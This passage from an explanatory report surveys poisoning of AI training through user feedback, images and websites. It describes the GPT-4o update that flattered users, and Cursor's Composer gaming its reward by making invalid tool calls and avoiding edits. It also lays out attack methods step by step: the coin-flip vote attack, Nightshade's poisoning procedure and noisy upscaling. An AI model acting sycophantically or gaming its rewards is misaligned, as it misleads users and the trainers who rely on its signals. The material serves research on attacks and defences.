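The team then tried several ways of training a smaller, 3-billion-parameter version on the data. The crudest was to have the model imitate everything people had written, which is roughly what many commentators thought Tay had done. After this training, the share of the model's replies that an automatic judge rated as good fell from 82.9% to 79.0%.

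This is the closest thing in the public record to a test of the popular story about Tay, and the damage was fairly mild. About 2.5 million human messages, many hostile, lowered the model's score for general reply quality by four percentage points. Trolls may not have caused all of that drop, because even polite users don't write the way a chatbot should. The score also doesn't measure how much more bigoted the model became.

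Methods that used the conversations more selectively worked better. The researchers trained a reward model, a program that predicts whether people would consider a reply good, and used it to label BlenderBot's past replies. They then trained the chatbot to produce more replies like the good ones and fewer like the bad ones. After two rounds, the reward model rated 94.5% of the small model's replies as good. This score probably overstates the improvement, because the same reward model had supplied the training labels. But evaluations of the finished chatbot, BlenderBot 3x, also showed a clear improvement, with 94.4% of its replies judged good compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3.

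#### Finding the trolls

A developer who learns from ratings has to decide whose ratings to believe. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested ways of doing this for a classifier that separates safe messages from offensive ones. Their most successful method works as follows:

1. Divide the rated messages into several parts. For each part, train a classifier on the others and use it to predict the ratings.
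2. Count how often each user's ratings disagree with the predictions.
3. Discard all the ratings from users who disagree too often. For the remaining users, discard only the individual ratings that disagree.
4. Train the final classifier on what is left.

With honest users only, the classifier mislabeled 4% of the test messages. The error rate rose to 31% when the researchers replaced half the users with trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time, which made about 40% of all the labels wrong. Filtering lowered the error rate to 12%, close to the 8% they achieved by removing the bad data when they knew exactly where it was.

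The method worked because someone who lies about one message tends to lie about others. It failed against what the researchers called "gaslight trolls", who submit only abuse that is hard to recognise and label all of it safe. Without a defence, these trolls raised the error rate to 21%. Five of the six defences raised it further, to between 28% and 38%, and the sixth made no difference.

The likely reason is that nobody else in the test data had submitted similar abuse with the correct label. A classifier whose only examples of such messages come from trolls will learn the trolls' incorrect labels. Spammers used much the same tactic when they voted "not spam" on their own mail, although a large mail provider has many honest spam reports to offset those votes.

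These experiments were small, with 200 messages and about ten per user. The team also tested detection on 527 real messages to BlenderBot 3, and again identified trolls more accurately when it considered everything a user had written.

When Xu and colleagues filtered out suspicious raters for BlenderBot 3x, the accuracy of their reward model rose only from 80.7% to 82.0%. It reached 88.8% when they instead trained it on about 23,000 labels from paid workers. The gain from filtering may have been small partly because there was less sabotage than the abusive messages suggested. The team found that people who behaved badly in conversation still seemed to give mostly genuine ratings.

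### OpenAI's flattering update, April 2025

Honest ratings can also make a model behave badly. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

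OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains such updates. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

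For example, suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users rate them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings count for 10% of the total, the frank answer wins by 0.77 to 0.63. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68, even though the users haven't changed their opinions and none of them has lied.

OpenAI's evidence for this explanation is incomplete. The company called it an "early assessment" and said the ratings had "likely" amplified the problem. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Training the same update without the ratings would help isolate their effect, but OpenAI doesn't describe such a test in its account. In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said more simply that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

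OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem partly because they relied on user feedback similar to that used in training. The company gave the update to a small group of users, who seemed to like it based on measures including thumbs-up ratings. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the user data. An attacker with enough accounts could exploit this weakness, because the votes that distorted the training might also make the updated model look popular in the test.

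Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understood every way it could go wrong. His comment appears in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*. OpenAI still defended the ratings as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release.

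### Voting a falsehood into a model

Unlike Tay's trolls, an attacker who can only vote on a model's answers can't teach it a particular lie unless the model writes that lie first, which it may never do. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes a way around this. The attacker prompts the model to choose at random between the lie and a harmless answer, then upvotes the lie when it appears.

For example, the attacker asks the model to flip a coin. On heads, the model should say that a "wag", an animal the attacker invented, lives in the African jungle and likes apples. On tails, it should say that no such species is known. The attacker upvotes the false answer each time it appears and downvotes the true one. If the developer later trains on these votes, the model may repeat the false claim to other users, even when their prompts don't mention a coin.

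The coin matters because training has the most effect when the model could easily go either way. In a simplified version of the problem, let $p$ be the probability of the false answer and $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ the model's preference for it. If the false answer earns a reward of 1 and the true one earns 0, the average push on $z$ is proportional to

$$\frac{dp}{dz} = p(1-p)$$

This is 0.25 when $p$ is 50% but about 0.01 when $p$ is 1%, so the coin flip makes each attempt about 25 times as effective. The researchers used more complicated training methods, but chose the coin flip for the same reason.

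They tested the attack on Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Of the 2,000 training examples, 200 were poisoned and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary preferences. Before the attack, the model chose the false statement about invented creatures in 5% of multiple-choice trials. Afterwards it did so in 51%, or 65% if the attacker had added the question "What is a Wag?" to the end of the coin-flip prompt. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

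The attack also worked with invented financial news, such as a 9% fall in American share prices. The model chose the false news in 80.7% of trials, up from 34%. As in the 250-document study, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their proportion. The model still chose the false news in 73% of trials when ordinary examples outnumbered poisoned ones by 100 to 1.

However, multiple-choice questions make the attack look stronger than it would be in normal use. When the researchers asked an open question about what a wag was, the model usually answered as it had before the attack. Even after training on 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it gave poisoned answers only 16% of the time. Under a second training method, the reported rates look much weaker, at 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones, although the researchers describe the attack as comparably effective.

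Computer code was the worrying exception. The team used 200 poisoned examples to make the model favour code that fetches data from a website without checking the site's security certificate, which lets an attacker intercept the connection. The model then wrote this insecure code in 60% of its answers to open programming requests. The researchers suggest it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to make it believe in a new animal.

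The researchers did not attack a commercial product. They tried the coin-flip prompt on GPT-5, which gave the false answer 43% of the time, but they could not train GPT-5 on the votes. A company might notice 200 coin-flip prompts from one account, or limit how much each account can contribute, as Bursztein recommended for spam filters. The attack would be harder to catch if it used many accounts and more varied prompts.

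### Retraining every few hours

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly a year, each with new post-training. Cursor, which makes programming software, retrains its coding model, Composer, much more often. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, describes releasing a new version as often as every five hours. ("RL" is reinforcement learning, or training by reward.) The post is undated, but AI Beat's *The agent learns to dodge* discussed it in March 2026.

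Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current model and turns users' reactions into rewards. It measures reactions such as whether the model's edits stay in the user's code and whether the user sends an annoyed follow-up, so users don't have to press a thumbs-up button. It then adjusts all the model's parameters, tests the new version, and releases it if the results are good. In one comparison, edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often after this training, and dissatisfied messages fell by 3.13%.

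The signal can be simple. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation for code completion that records a success if the user presses Tab to accept a suggestion, and a failure if the user does something else or waits ten seconds.

This kind of training shares the features that made the vote experiment worrying, since outsiders supply the rewards and the model writes code. An attacker could ask for many small programs, keep the insecure ones and complain about the rest. But Cursor's billions of tokens would dilute those reactions far more than the ordinary examples did in the laboratory, and the company says its signal is so noisy that training needs large batches to make any progress. Whether a few hundred false reactions would matter at that scale is unknown.

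The safeguards Jackson and colleagues describe are tests for a drop in performance before each release and monitoring afterwards. These resemble Bursztein's "golden dataset" and have the same blind spots. The post doesn't discuss malicious users, although a company might not disclose attacks by them or filters against them.

Cursor does describe two occasions when Composer learned unwanted behavior without anyone trying to corrupt it. Composer sometimes has to call a tool, such as a command that reads a file. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail a task, which let it avoid a penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Later, the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it lost no reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed through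 monitoring that the model was editing less, and changed the reward.

OpenAI began rolling back its sycophantic update about three days after completing it. At Cursor's fastest rate, a company could release 14 new versions in that time. It could correct a mistake within hours, but it would have much less time to notice a gradual change before training the next version on users' reactions to the last one.

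### How close these cases come to a backdoor

Model parameters changed in the cases of BlenderBot 3x, OpenAI's update, Composer and the vote experiment, while Luda and Grok apparently did not learn from the users who provoked them.

No attacker planted a hidden trigger in any of the known cases. Anyone could have set off Grok's mirroring by writing an extremist post, but the behaviour came from an instruction and was visible to everyone. Composer's broken tool calls were closer to a planted trigger in one respect, because the model had learned them from live use and produced them only in certain situations. But nobody had chosen those situations, and the behaviour was no use to an attacker.

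The vote experiment comes closest, because it changed a model through ordinary prompts and ratings and left its general abilities intact. But "What is a wag?" is a subject rather than a trigger, and anyone who asked for that kind of program would get the insecure code. Hillel and colleagues mention earlier research that planted triggers through poisoned ratings. Those attacks typically assumed the attacker could write the model's answers as well as rate them, which ordinary users can't do.

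## Artists' tools that alter images against training, 2023 to 2026

Image generators learn from captioned pictures that developers collect from the web, often without asking the people who made them. In 2023 and 2024, computer scientists at the University of Chicago released two free programs that artists can use to alter their pictures before posting them. Artists use Glaze to stop a model from copying their personal style, and Nightshade to spoil what a model learns about a whole subject, such as dogs, for everyone who uses the model.

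Both programs are poisoning tools in the strict sense, because they have no effect unless a model trains on the altered pictures.

### How a model connects words with pictures

The Chicago team, Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023), in *Glaze*, describe a text-to-image model in simplified form. A feature extractor $\Phi$ turns a picture $x$ into a list of numbers, its features, which record things like objects, colours and style more compactly than the pixels do. A generator $G$ reads the caption $s$ and produces a list of its own. Training adjusts the generator's parameters until

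$$G(s) \approx \Phi(x)$$

When a user later types a prompt, the generator produces features for it, and a decoder turns them into a new picture. (In a diffusion model, now the usual kind, the generator reaches those features gradually, by starting with random noise and removing a little at a time.)

The generator therefore learns from a picture's features, not from what people see in it. The two normally agree, but small, chosen changes to the pixels can change the features greatly. If someone alters a photograph of a dog so that its features resemble a cat's, people still see a dog and caption it "dog", and the generator learns to produce cats when prompted for dogs.

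### Glaze and the copying of a style

Someone can imitate an artist by fine-tuning an open model such as Stable Diffusion on as few as 20 of the artist's works. The fine-tuning took the Chicago team about 18 minutes on an ordinary graphics card. A Reddit user did this with the work of the American artist Hollie Mengert and gave the model away.

Glaze first makes a copy of the artwork in a very different style, such as Van Gogh's. It then looks for a small change $\delta$ to the original that gives it nearly the same features as the copy:

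$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathrm{Dist}\big(\Phi(x+\delta),\ \Phi(\Omega(x,T))\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta| < p$$

Here $\Omega(x,T)$ is the copy in the target style $T$, and $p$ limits how much the picture may visibly change. The copy shows the same scene as the original, so the change is almost entirely in style. The team set $p$ to 0.05 on a scale that estimates how different two images look to people. More than 92% of the 1,156 artists surveyed were willing to post pictures altered that much.

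The researchers then fine-tuned models on protected and unprotected work and asked artists whether the protection had succeeded. For four working artists, 94.3% of the ratings were favourable with Glaze, compared with 4.6% without it. The figure was still 87.2% when artists could protect only a quarter of their online work.

The researchers also tested Glaze on scenario.gg, a commercial service that trained a model specially on each customer's uploaded pictures. Glaze raised the share of favourable ratings from 6.2% to 92.5%. This is good evidence that altered pictures changed what a working commercial system learned, because the team compared the same artists with and without Glaze. But the researchers uploaded the pictures themselves, and they did not show any effect on a model that the public shared.

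### Nightshade, step by step

Nightshade's target is the base model, the one that everybody starts from. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, created poisoned images like this:

1. Choose a concept to attack, such as "dog", and an unrelated one to replace it with, such as "cat".
2. Collect ordinary captioned pictures of dogs. Use a model's text encoder, which turns words into numbers, to find the captions closest in meaning to "dog", and pick some of the top 5,000 at random. The random choice makes it harder for a defender to reproduce the set.
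3. Ask an open image generator for "a photo of a cat" many times. These typical cats serve as anchors.
4. Pair each dog picture with an anchor and alter it until its features are close to the anchor's.
5. Publish the altered pictures with their original, honest captions.

For a dog picture $x_t$ with caption $t$ and an anchor $x^a$, the fourth step solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert F(x_t+\delta)-F(x^a)\rVert_2^2+\alpha\cdot\max\big(\lVert\delta\rVert_{\mathrm{LPIPS}}-p,\ 0\big)$$

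Here $F$ is the feature extractor. The first term falls as the dog's features approach the cat's. The second is a penalty, weighted by the constant $\alpha$, that applies only when the visible change exceeds the limit $p$ of 0.07, measured on the same scale as for Glaze. Each picture took about 94 seconds to process on a powerful graphics card.

MediaNama (2024) quoted the developers' example of an altered image in which people see a cow in a green field but a model detects a large leather purse lying in the grass. The developers also said the effect would survive cropping, compression and screenshots, though the changes were easier to see on pictures with flat colours.

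Artists who use Nightshade enter a single word that describes the picture. According to the Glaze Project's *Nightshade Software User Guide*, the attack is strongest when all pictures of a concept are altered in the same way, for example when every picture of a car is changed to look like a cow to a model. Artists who have never met can therefore reinforce each other's effect on a model.

### Why a few images can be enough

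Shan and colleagues observed that a huge training set contains little about any one thing. They examined LAION-Aesthetic, a public collection of 600 million captioned images. More than 92% of the nouns in its captions each appeared with fewer than 240,000 images, or 0.04% of the total. An attacker targeting one of these nouns has to outweigh only its images and those of closely related things.

The poisoned images also reinforce each other. Ordinary pictures of dogs differ in pose, background and style, so each one pushes the model's parameters in a somewhat different direction, and many of the pushes cancel out. The poisoned images all push towards the same typical cat. Random pushes add up in proportion to the square root of their number, so if 2,500 clean images pushed in completely random directions, their combined push would be only about as strong as that of 50 images pushing in the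 same direction. Real pictures of dogs push in much more similar directions than that, but this is roughly why a small number of poisoned images can outweigh many more clean ones.

The team tested the method on four models. It trained one, LD-CC, from scratch on a million captioned images. It started with pretrained versions of the other three, Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd, and trained each further on 100,000 new captioned images (50,000 according to the paper's appendix). Those three were open models from 2022 and 2023, old by the standards of 2026.

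As a baseline, the researchers put the wrong captions on pictures. This attack needed 500 to 1,000 images per concept. An attack counted as a success if the model produced an image of something else when prompted for the concept. Nightshade's success rate was 70% to 80% with 50 images and more than 84% with 200. It also worked when the attacker prepared the images with one model and the victim trained another. With 200 images, the success rate was at least 72% for every pairing of the four models.

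#### How far the numbers stretch

The 100,000-image updates make the attack look easier than it would be against a large company. If 0.1% of the new captions mention dogs, as in the wider collection, the update contains only about 100 unpoisoned pictures of dogs. An attacker who adds 100 poisoned ones supplies half of the new training images for that subject. Still, it is striking that the new images so easily overrode the model's earlier training, which included nearly a million images related to the average concept.

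In LD-CC, a model trained on only a million images, the number of poisoned images needed for 90% success rose in proportion to the number of clean images related to the concept, averaging about 2% of them. About 0.1% of LAION-Aesthetic, or some 624,000 images, is related to dragons. If the 2% ratio held at that scale, an attacker would need about 12,500 poisoned dragon images. This is a long extrapolation from LD-CC, and a company could train on far more than the roughly 600 million images in LAION-Aesthetic.

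The amount of clean data mattered far less in the 250-document study of language models, probably because its SUDO trigger was so rare that no clean examples counteracted the poisoned ones. By contrast, "dragon" has hundreds of thousands of clean examples, and a larger training set includes more.

#### Spread to other words

The attack also affects words related to the poisoned concept, so a user can't avoid it by choosing a synonym. After training on 200 poisoned images of one concept, Stable Diffusion XL failed on 96% of requests for that concept and 94% of requests using the words closest to it in meaning. The failure rate was 79% for the next group of words and 36% for one further out. For the 1,929 most distant concepts it was 5%, no worse than an unpoisoned model. A model poisoned on "fantasy art" also produced wrong images for "a painting by Michael Whelan", a fantasy artist.

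When the team poisoned 250 concepts with 100 images each, Stable Diffusion XL did badly on almost every prompt, including ones as general as "a person". Its score for how well images match their prompts fell from 0.33 to 0.24, while random noise scores 0.20. The attack took 25,000 poisoned images, which would be a fifth of the new data if the update again included 100,000 clean images. For similar damage, LD-CC needed about 500 poisoned concepts, or 50,000 poisoned images added to a million.

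#### The defences that the team tried

Developers often discard pictures that don't match their captions. In the Nightshade team's test, such a filter caught 89% of mislabelled pictures but only 47% of Nightshade's, and it wrongly rejected 10% of clean ones. Rejecting the images on which a model made the largest errors also caught 47%. At that rate, 159 of 300 poisoned images remained, more than enough to corrupt a model. Replacing every caption with an automatically generated one hardly helped either, because the captioning program usually still recognised the original subject, such as a dog.

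A third tool, Kudurru, from the start-up Spawning, detects mass downloading from a website and lets the owner send back pictures that don't match the request. *Artists employ tech weapons against AI copycats*, an Agence France-Presse report published by TRT World, said that more than a thousand sites had joined its network. Because the pictures are mislabelled, an ordinary caption filter would probably remove most of them.

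### Millions of downloads and no confirmed damage

Glaze, released in March 2023, had more than 740,000 downloads by June and, according to VentureBeat, over 2.3 million by March 2024. Nightshade followed on 18 January 2024 and had 250,000 downloads in its first five days. A French article, *Empoisonner les données d'une IA est-il un crime*, gives the highest figure, nearly nine million downloads for the two programs combined.

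Download counts don't measure how many altered pictures people posted, or how many a company collected and trained on. An artist may download every new version, or install the program and never use it. Many of the downloads were of Glaze, which has little effect on a base model. When the researchers tried Glaze's method for Nightshade's purpose, they needed 800 images per concept, about as many as with plain mislabelling.

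Neither the Nightshade paper nor the press accounts of the program's popularity describe any effect on a commercial image generator. The paper's success rates all come from models that the researchers poisoned themselves.

An effect as strong as the one in the laboratory would be hard to miss. If a popular generator began to draw cows for people who asked for cars, thousands of users would post the results, and anyone with a copy of Nightshade could check whether it turned cars into cows. The lack of such reports is therefore better evidence of failure than the lack of any known hidden backdoor. It is weaker evidence against subtler effects. With 25 poisoned images, participants in the team's study found just 40% of the seemingly correct pictures usable, and the public might blame a few deformed dogs on an ordinary bad model.

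If the poisoning failed, artists' pictures may have been too few or spread over too many subjects, or companies may have filtered them out. The researchers had told Google, Meta, OpenAI and Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, about the method before publication.

Nightshade could also achieve its purpose without damaging any model. Shan and colleagues wanted to make it risky to ignore artists' requests not to train on their work. A company that detects altered pictures and discards them has done what those artists asked. It isn't publicly known whether any company has left out artists' work for this reason.

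### How to remove Glaze

A forger can also try to clean the pictures before training. Within three months of Glaze's release, people were smoothing protected images to erase its changes, but the Chicago team found that this didn't work. IMPRESS, a more serious attempt, followed later in 2023. The team objected that its evaluation relied on automatic scores instead of human judges, and that the method worked poorly for contemporary artists.

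In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, but not Nightshade. They chose five historical and five contemporary artists, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 protected works by each, and generated pictures for ten prompts. Five paid judges compared each picture with one from a model trained on the same artist's unprotected work. The judges should prefer the picture from the model trained on protected work about 50% of the time if the protection had no effect, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

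Glaze did worse than its makers had reported, even when no one tried to remove it. With a standard fine-tuning script, the judges preferred the forgery from protected work 30% of the time, whereas the original Glaze results implied at most 10%. Hönig and colleagues attributed the gap to small differences between their script and the Chicago team's, and artists can't control which script a forger uses.

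Their best single method, noisy upscaling, was also simple. They added random noise to the protected picture, then ran it through an ordinary upscaler, a program that enlarges images and cleans them up. The noise masked Glaze's careful changes, and the upscaler, which had been trained partly on noisy pictures, removed the noise. This raised the median for Glaze to 40%. Across the three tools, noisy upscaling worked about equally well for contemporary artists (43.5%) and historical ones (42.2%).

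When the researchers took the best result from four methods, forgeries based on Glazed work were indistinguishable from those based on unprotected work for most of the artists. Comparing the best of four attempts with a single attempt somewhat favours the forger, but a real forger can also make four attempts.

The judges were not artists, because most of the artists the researchers approached were reluctant to join a study that might discredit the tools. Ordinary viewers' judgments are still relevant, since many of an artist's customers are not artists either. The study covered only ten artists' work, and the results varied widely from artist to artist, so it provides little evidence about which artists are most at risk.

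#### What the Chicago team conceded

In its reply, the Glaze Project confirmed that noisy upscaling significantly affected the first version of Glaze and had some effect on version 2.0. It argued that the method also often ruined the picture, especially faces, textured art and high-contrast work, because the upscaler replaces the artist's details with estimated ones. This argument was based partly on the team's own imitation of the attack, and the team later acknowledged that the original code produced better images. It then released Glaze 2.1, with changes to resist the method.

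An update can't protect pictures already online. The Chicago team expects artists to replace them, but forgers and web archives may keep the old copies. Hönig and colleagues point out that the forger always acts after the artist and can wait for a technique that defeats the artist's chosen protection. The Glaze paper had also warned that a future method might break Glaze's protection.

The remaining disagreement is about what artists should do. Critics argued that a tool that doesn't work may persuade artists to post pictures they would otherwise have kept offline. The Glaze Project took them to be making the broader claim that imperfect protection is worse than none, and replied that virus scanners and spam filters are imperfect too.

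The value of Glaze depends on what artists would do without it. Among the artists in the Glaze survey who posted work online, 53% had already cut back or expected to. More than half of that group thought cutting back would significantly hurt their careers. For artists who will post anyway, Glaze takes a few minutes of computing and may stop careless forgers. It isn't a good enough reason to post a picture they would otherwise keep private.

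### LightShed and the detection of Nightshade

*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025), by a team from Cambridge, Darmstadt and San Antonio, describes a program that detects images altered by Nightshade. In the team's tests, it recognised 99.98% of them and raised no false alarms on clean images. The filters that the Chicago team had tried caught less than half of Nightshade's images.

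The University of Cambridge describes a program that works in three stages. It determines whether someone has altered an image with a known tool, learns from publicly available examples what the alterations look like, and removes them.

Nightshade's popularity makes detection possible. Anyone can download the tool, run it on thousands of pictures and train a detector on the results. The changes differ from picture to picture, but they all come from the same program and evidently have something in common. If each artist had used a private method, developers would not have had this supply of examples.

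The Chicago paper argued that a filter to detect altered images would have to process millions or billions of them, and that even an efficient filter would leave artists better off because their pictures would be dropped from the training set. This holds only if the developer discards the pictures the filter finds. A developer could instead clean them and train on them, so LightShed's ability to remove the alterations is more damaging than its ability to detect them.

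The LightShed researchers share their code only on request and for research, according to their project page, but a large company could presumably build its own version. An undated list on the Glaze Project's site gives IMPRESS and noisy upscaling as the two known attacks on Glaze and doesn't mention LightShed. The project's home page has since announced Glaze 2.2, but it mentions changes against a new attack only for version 2.1.

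Protective alterations may be getting even easier to remove. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) argues that ordinary image-editing models now threaten such alterations in general, and that the threat will probably grow as those models improve. The researchers notified the makers of the affected tools before publishing.

### Can an ordinary word be a trigger?

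Shan and colleagues distinguish their attack from backdoors on the grounds that it affects everyday prompts and needs no trigger. Yet a model that draws a cat whenever a prompt contains "dog", and otherwise works normally, seems like a model with a backdoor, because its parameters have changed, a specific word sets off the behaviour, and the attacker chose both the word and the result.

Being an ordinary word doesn't disqualify "dog" by itself. The agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned reacted to any file path containing "anthropic", which is also a word that people type for their own reasons. What matters more is how long the behaviour could stay hidden. If a fraction $f$ of prompts contain the word, the chance that $n$ random test prompts all miss it is

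$$(1-f)^n$$

Suppose that one prompt in a thousand mentions a dog. A developer who tries 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of missing the problem, and one who tries 10,000 has about a 0.005% chance. In practice the chance would be lower, because standard tests of image generators deliberately include common objects such as dogs. If the problem appears only with an invented string that nobody types by accident, the share of ordinary prompts containing it is practically zero, so running more of them doesn't help.

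Nightshade also changes the images a model produces for a word. A model that has learned to draw cats for "dog" no longer draws dogs normally when given that word, and the damage extends to "puppy" and "husky". The SUDO backdoor instead adds a second behaviour that appears with the trigger, and the language model can still write normally about any subject without it. Nightshade's effect is more like that of poisoning that makes a chatbot give slanted answers about a politician, since in both cases the model gets a particular subject wrong.

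Poisoning a rare word, such as the name of an obscure character, would make the attack more like a backdoor. Few testers would try the word, and the attack would need less poison because there would be fewer unpoisoned pictures to outweigh. But an attacker would gain little by typing the word themselves, since they could have asked directly for the picture it produces. To harm anyone else, they would have to wait for another person to type it.

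In the laboratory, Nightshade changes a model's parameters. A model with only one poisoned concept still behaves normally on unrelated subjects, but a model with 250 does not. Nightshade also differs from a backdoor because a common word can't serve as a hidden trigger, and the attacker's control is of little use. Glaze is even less like a backdoor. It changes what a forger's model learns about one artist's style, and the forger sees the result the first time they ask for a picture in that style. Neither tool is known to have changed a commercial base model.

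## State-linked websites and chatbot answers, 2022 to 2026

A government can pay for millions of words of text and choose subjects on which chatbots have few other sources. The best-known example is the Pravda network, also called Portal Kombat, a group of websites that automatically republish pro-Russian material for readers in many countries. The American Sunlight Project, a Washington nonprofit that campaigns against disinformation, coined the term "LLM grooming" for planting text meant to make language models repeat a narrative.

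News reports often say the network has poisoned chatbots. Most of the evidence comes from chatbots that can search the web, so it is hard to tell whether the model learned a falsehood in training or had just found it online.

### How the Pravda network works

The first detailed account came from VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign interference online. According to its report *Portal Kombat* (2024), analysts started from one site aimed at France and found 192 others through shared servers, page designs and icons. The oldest group, 147 sites dating back as far as 2013, carried local news for places in Russia and Ukraine, much of it about sport and festivals. Between April and December 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the operators added 41 sites aimed mainly at Russian speakers in Ukrainian towns. In June 2023 they launched five more with "pravda",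 the Russian word for truth, in their addresses, for France, Poland, Spain, the German-speaking countries, and Britain and the United States. These five have no connection with the Russian media outlets called Pravda, according to *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab).

The sites use software to copy posts from Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and the websites of local institutions, translate them where necessary, and publish them around the clock. They do no reporting of their own, and nobody seems to check the results. One French article rendered the name of the foreign minister, Catherine Colonna, as "The Column". VIGINUM took mistakes like this as a sign that the operator was Russian or at least spoke Russian. The operators do choose sources carefully for each country, including some very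 small ones, such as a Telegram channel with 474 subscribers that supplied the French site.

In less than three months in the summer of 2023, the five "pravda" sites published 152,464 articles, or roughly 340 per site per day. That November, they averaged about 31,000 visits each. If they were still publishing at the same rate, they got about three visits per new article.

A few weeks after VIGINUM's report, European fact-checkers wrote in EDMO's *Russian disinformation network Pravda grew bigger in the EU* (2024) that the network had expanded significantly. NewsGuard, a company that sells ratings of news sites and data on false claims, counted about 150 sites by March 2025. Seed Daily quotes its estimate of 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day. Because the sites repost and translate the same material, the number of different stories must be much smaller.

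### Who the sites are for

The American Sunlight Project examined 108 new domains and subdomains of the network in *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) and concluded that the network "appears to be set up to flood large-language models" with pro-Kremlin content. According to Resilience Media's summary, part of the reasoning is that the sites are clunky, mistranslated and hard to navigate. Sites meant for people would presumably be better built, so these are probably meant for machines.

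This is a reasonable guess but weak evidence of intent. Cheap automation also tends to produce bad sites with few readers, especially if somebody is paying by the article. VIGINUM had attributed the volume of publishing to the aim of reaching a wide audience, partly through search engines. DFRLab gave a similar explanation in February 2025 and added that reposting helped Russian media get around sanctions. The network was also already setting up sites for Ukrainian towns in April 2022, about seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, though the operators may have found a second use for the sites later.

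The American Sunlight Project is also an advocacy group with strong political views. In a text reproduced by the AI Incident Database, it accused the Trump administration of putting a "for-sale sign" on American information. The group therefore has a reason to stress the danger, though that doesn't make its inference wrong.

DFRLab later became much more confident, writing in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) that the network is "almost certainly intended" to shape the answers of certain language models. The article also reports finding the network's pages in Common Crawl, but crawlers collect pages regardless of their owners' intent.

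John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, made the most direct statement about influencing AI. The Decoder quotes him telling a Moscow conference that more diverse information has more influence on the training of future AI. His remark is evidence of what he thought, not of what the network's operators intended. A contract or instructions from the operators would settle the question, but the case for intent rests on what the sites look like.

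### Three audits of chatbot answers

#### NewsGuard, March 2025

NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots, including ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity, on 15 false stories that the network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025. The chatbots repeated the false claims in 33% of their answers. This figure received wide attention, including in Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), and is still the one people usually quote.

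NewsGuard's audit of 15 stories shows only that some chatbots repeated some of them. Its researchers claimed more, writing that the network's 3.6 million articles "are now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems". *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, the Alliance for Securing Democracy's summary of the findings, went further and stated that the material enters the training data of major chatbots, which a test of answers alone can't establish. It also reported that the chatbots repeated at least 207 false claims. That number can't have come from a test of 15 stories, and more likely describes everything the network had published.

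NewsGuard sells information about unreliable sources, so it benefits if AI companies worry about them. Outsiders also couldn't check its work. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) complained that NewsGuard had not released all its prompts or its scoring rules. They also said it used obscure prompts meant to get past safety filters, and counted answers that endorsed a false claim together with answers that identified it as disinformation. If they are right about the counting, some of the answers in the 33% were accurate.

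#### Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025

Alyukov and colleagues ran their own test of ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 on 22 April 2025. They used 13 English prompts. Five came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned well-known false claims that major news outlets had debunked, and five closely followed very specific stories on Pravda sites, such as ones about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. They entered each prompt into the ordinary web version of each chatbot four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, producing 416 answers.

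An answer counted as supporting disinformation if it confirmed the false claim, and 21 answers (5%) did. Citations of Pravda sites were counted separately. They appeared in 34 answers (8%), but only four of those used the link to support the claim. Most of the others warned that the claim was unverified or connected it to known disinformation. About a third presented the Pravda site as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives an invented story undeserved credibility.

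The team received no funding for the study, although it grew out of two grant-supported projects. The researchers argue that exaggerating foreign manipulation can reduce trust in news and increase support for repressive policies, and that the people running Kremlin campaigns already exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

#### The Global Disinformation Index, October 2026

The Global Disinformation Index, a nonprofit that assesses news sites for disinformation risk, commissioned a test of Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large for *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). The questions covered topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream media had barely touched. For each model, 128 answers concerned false or contested claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of them and Mistral in 71%.

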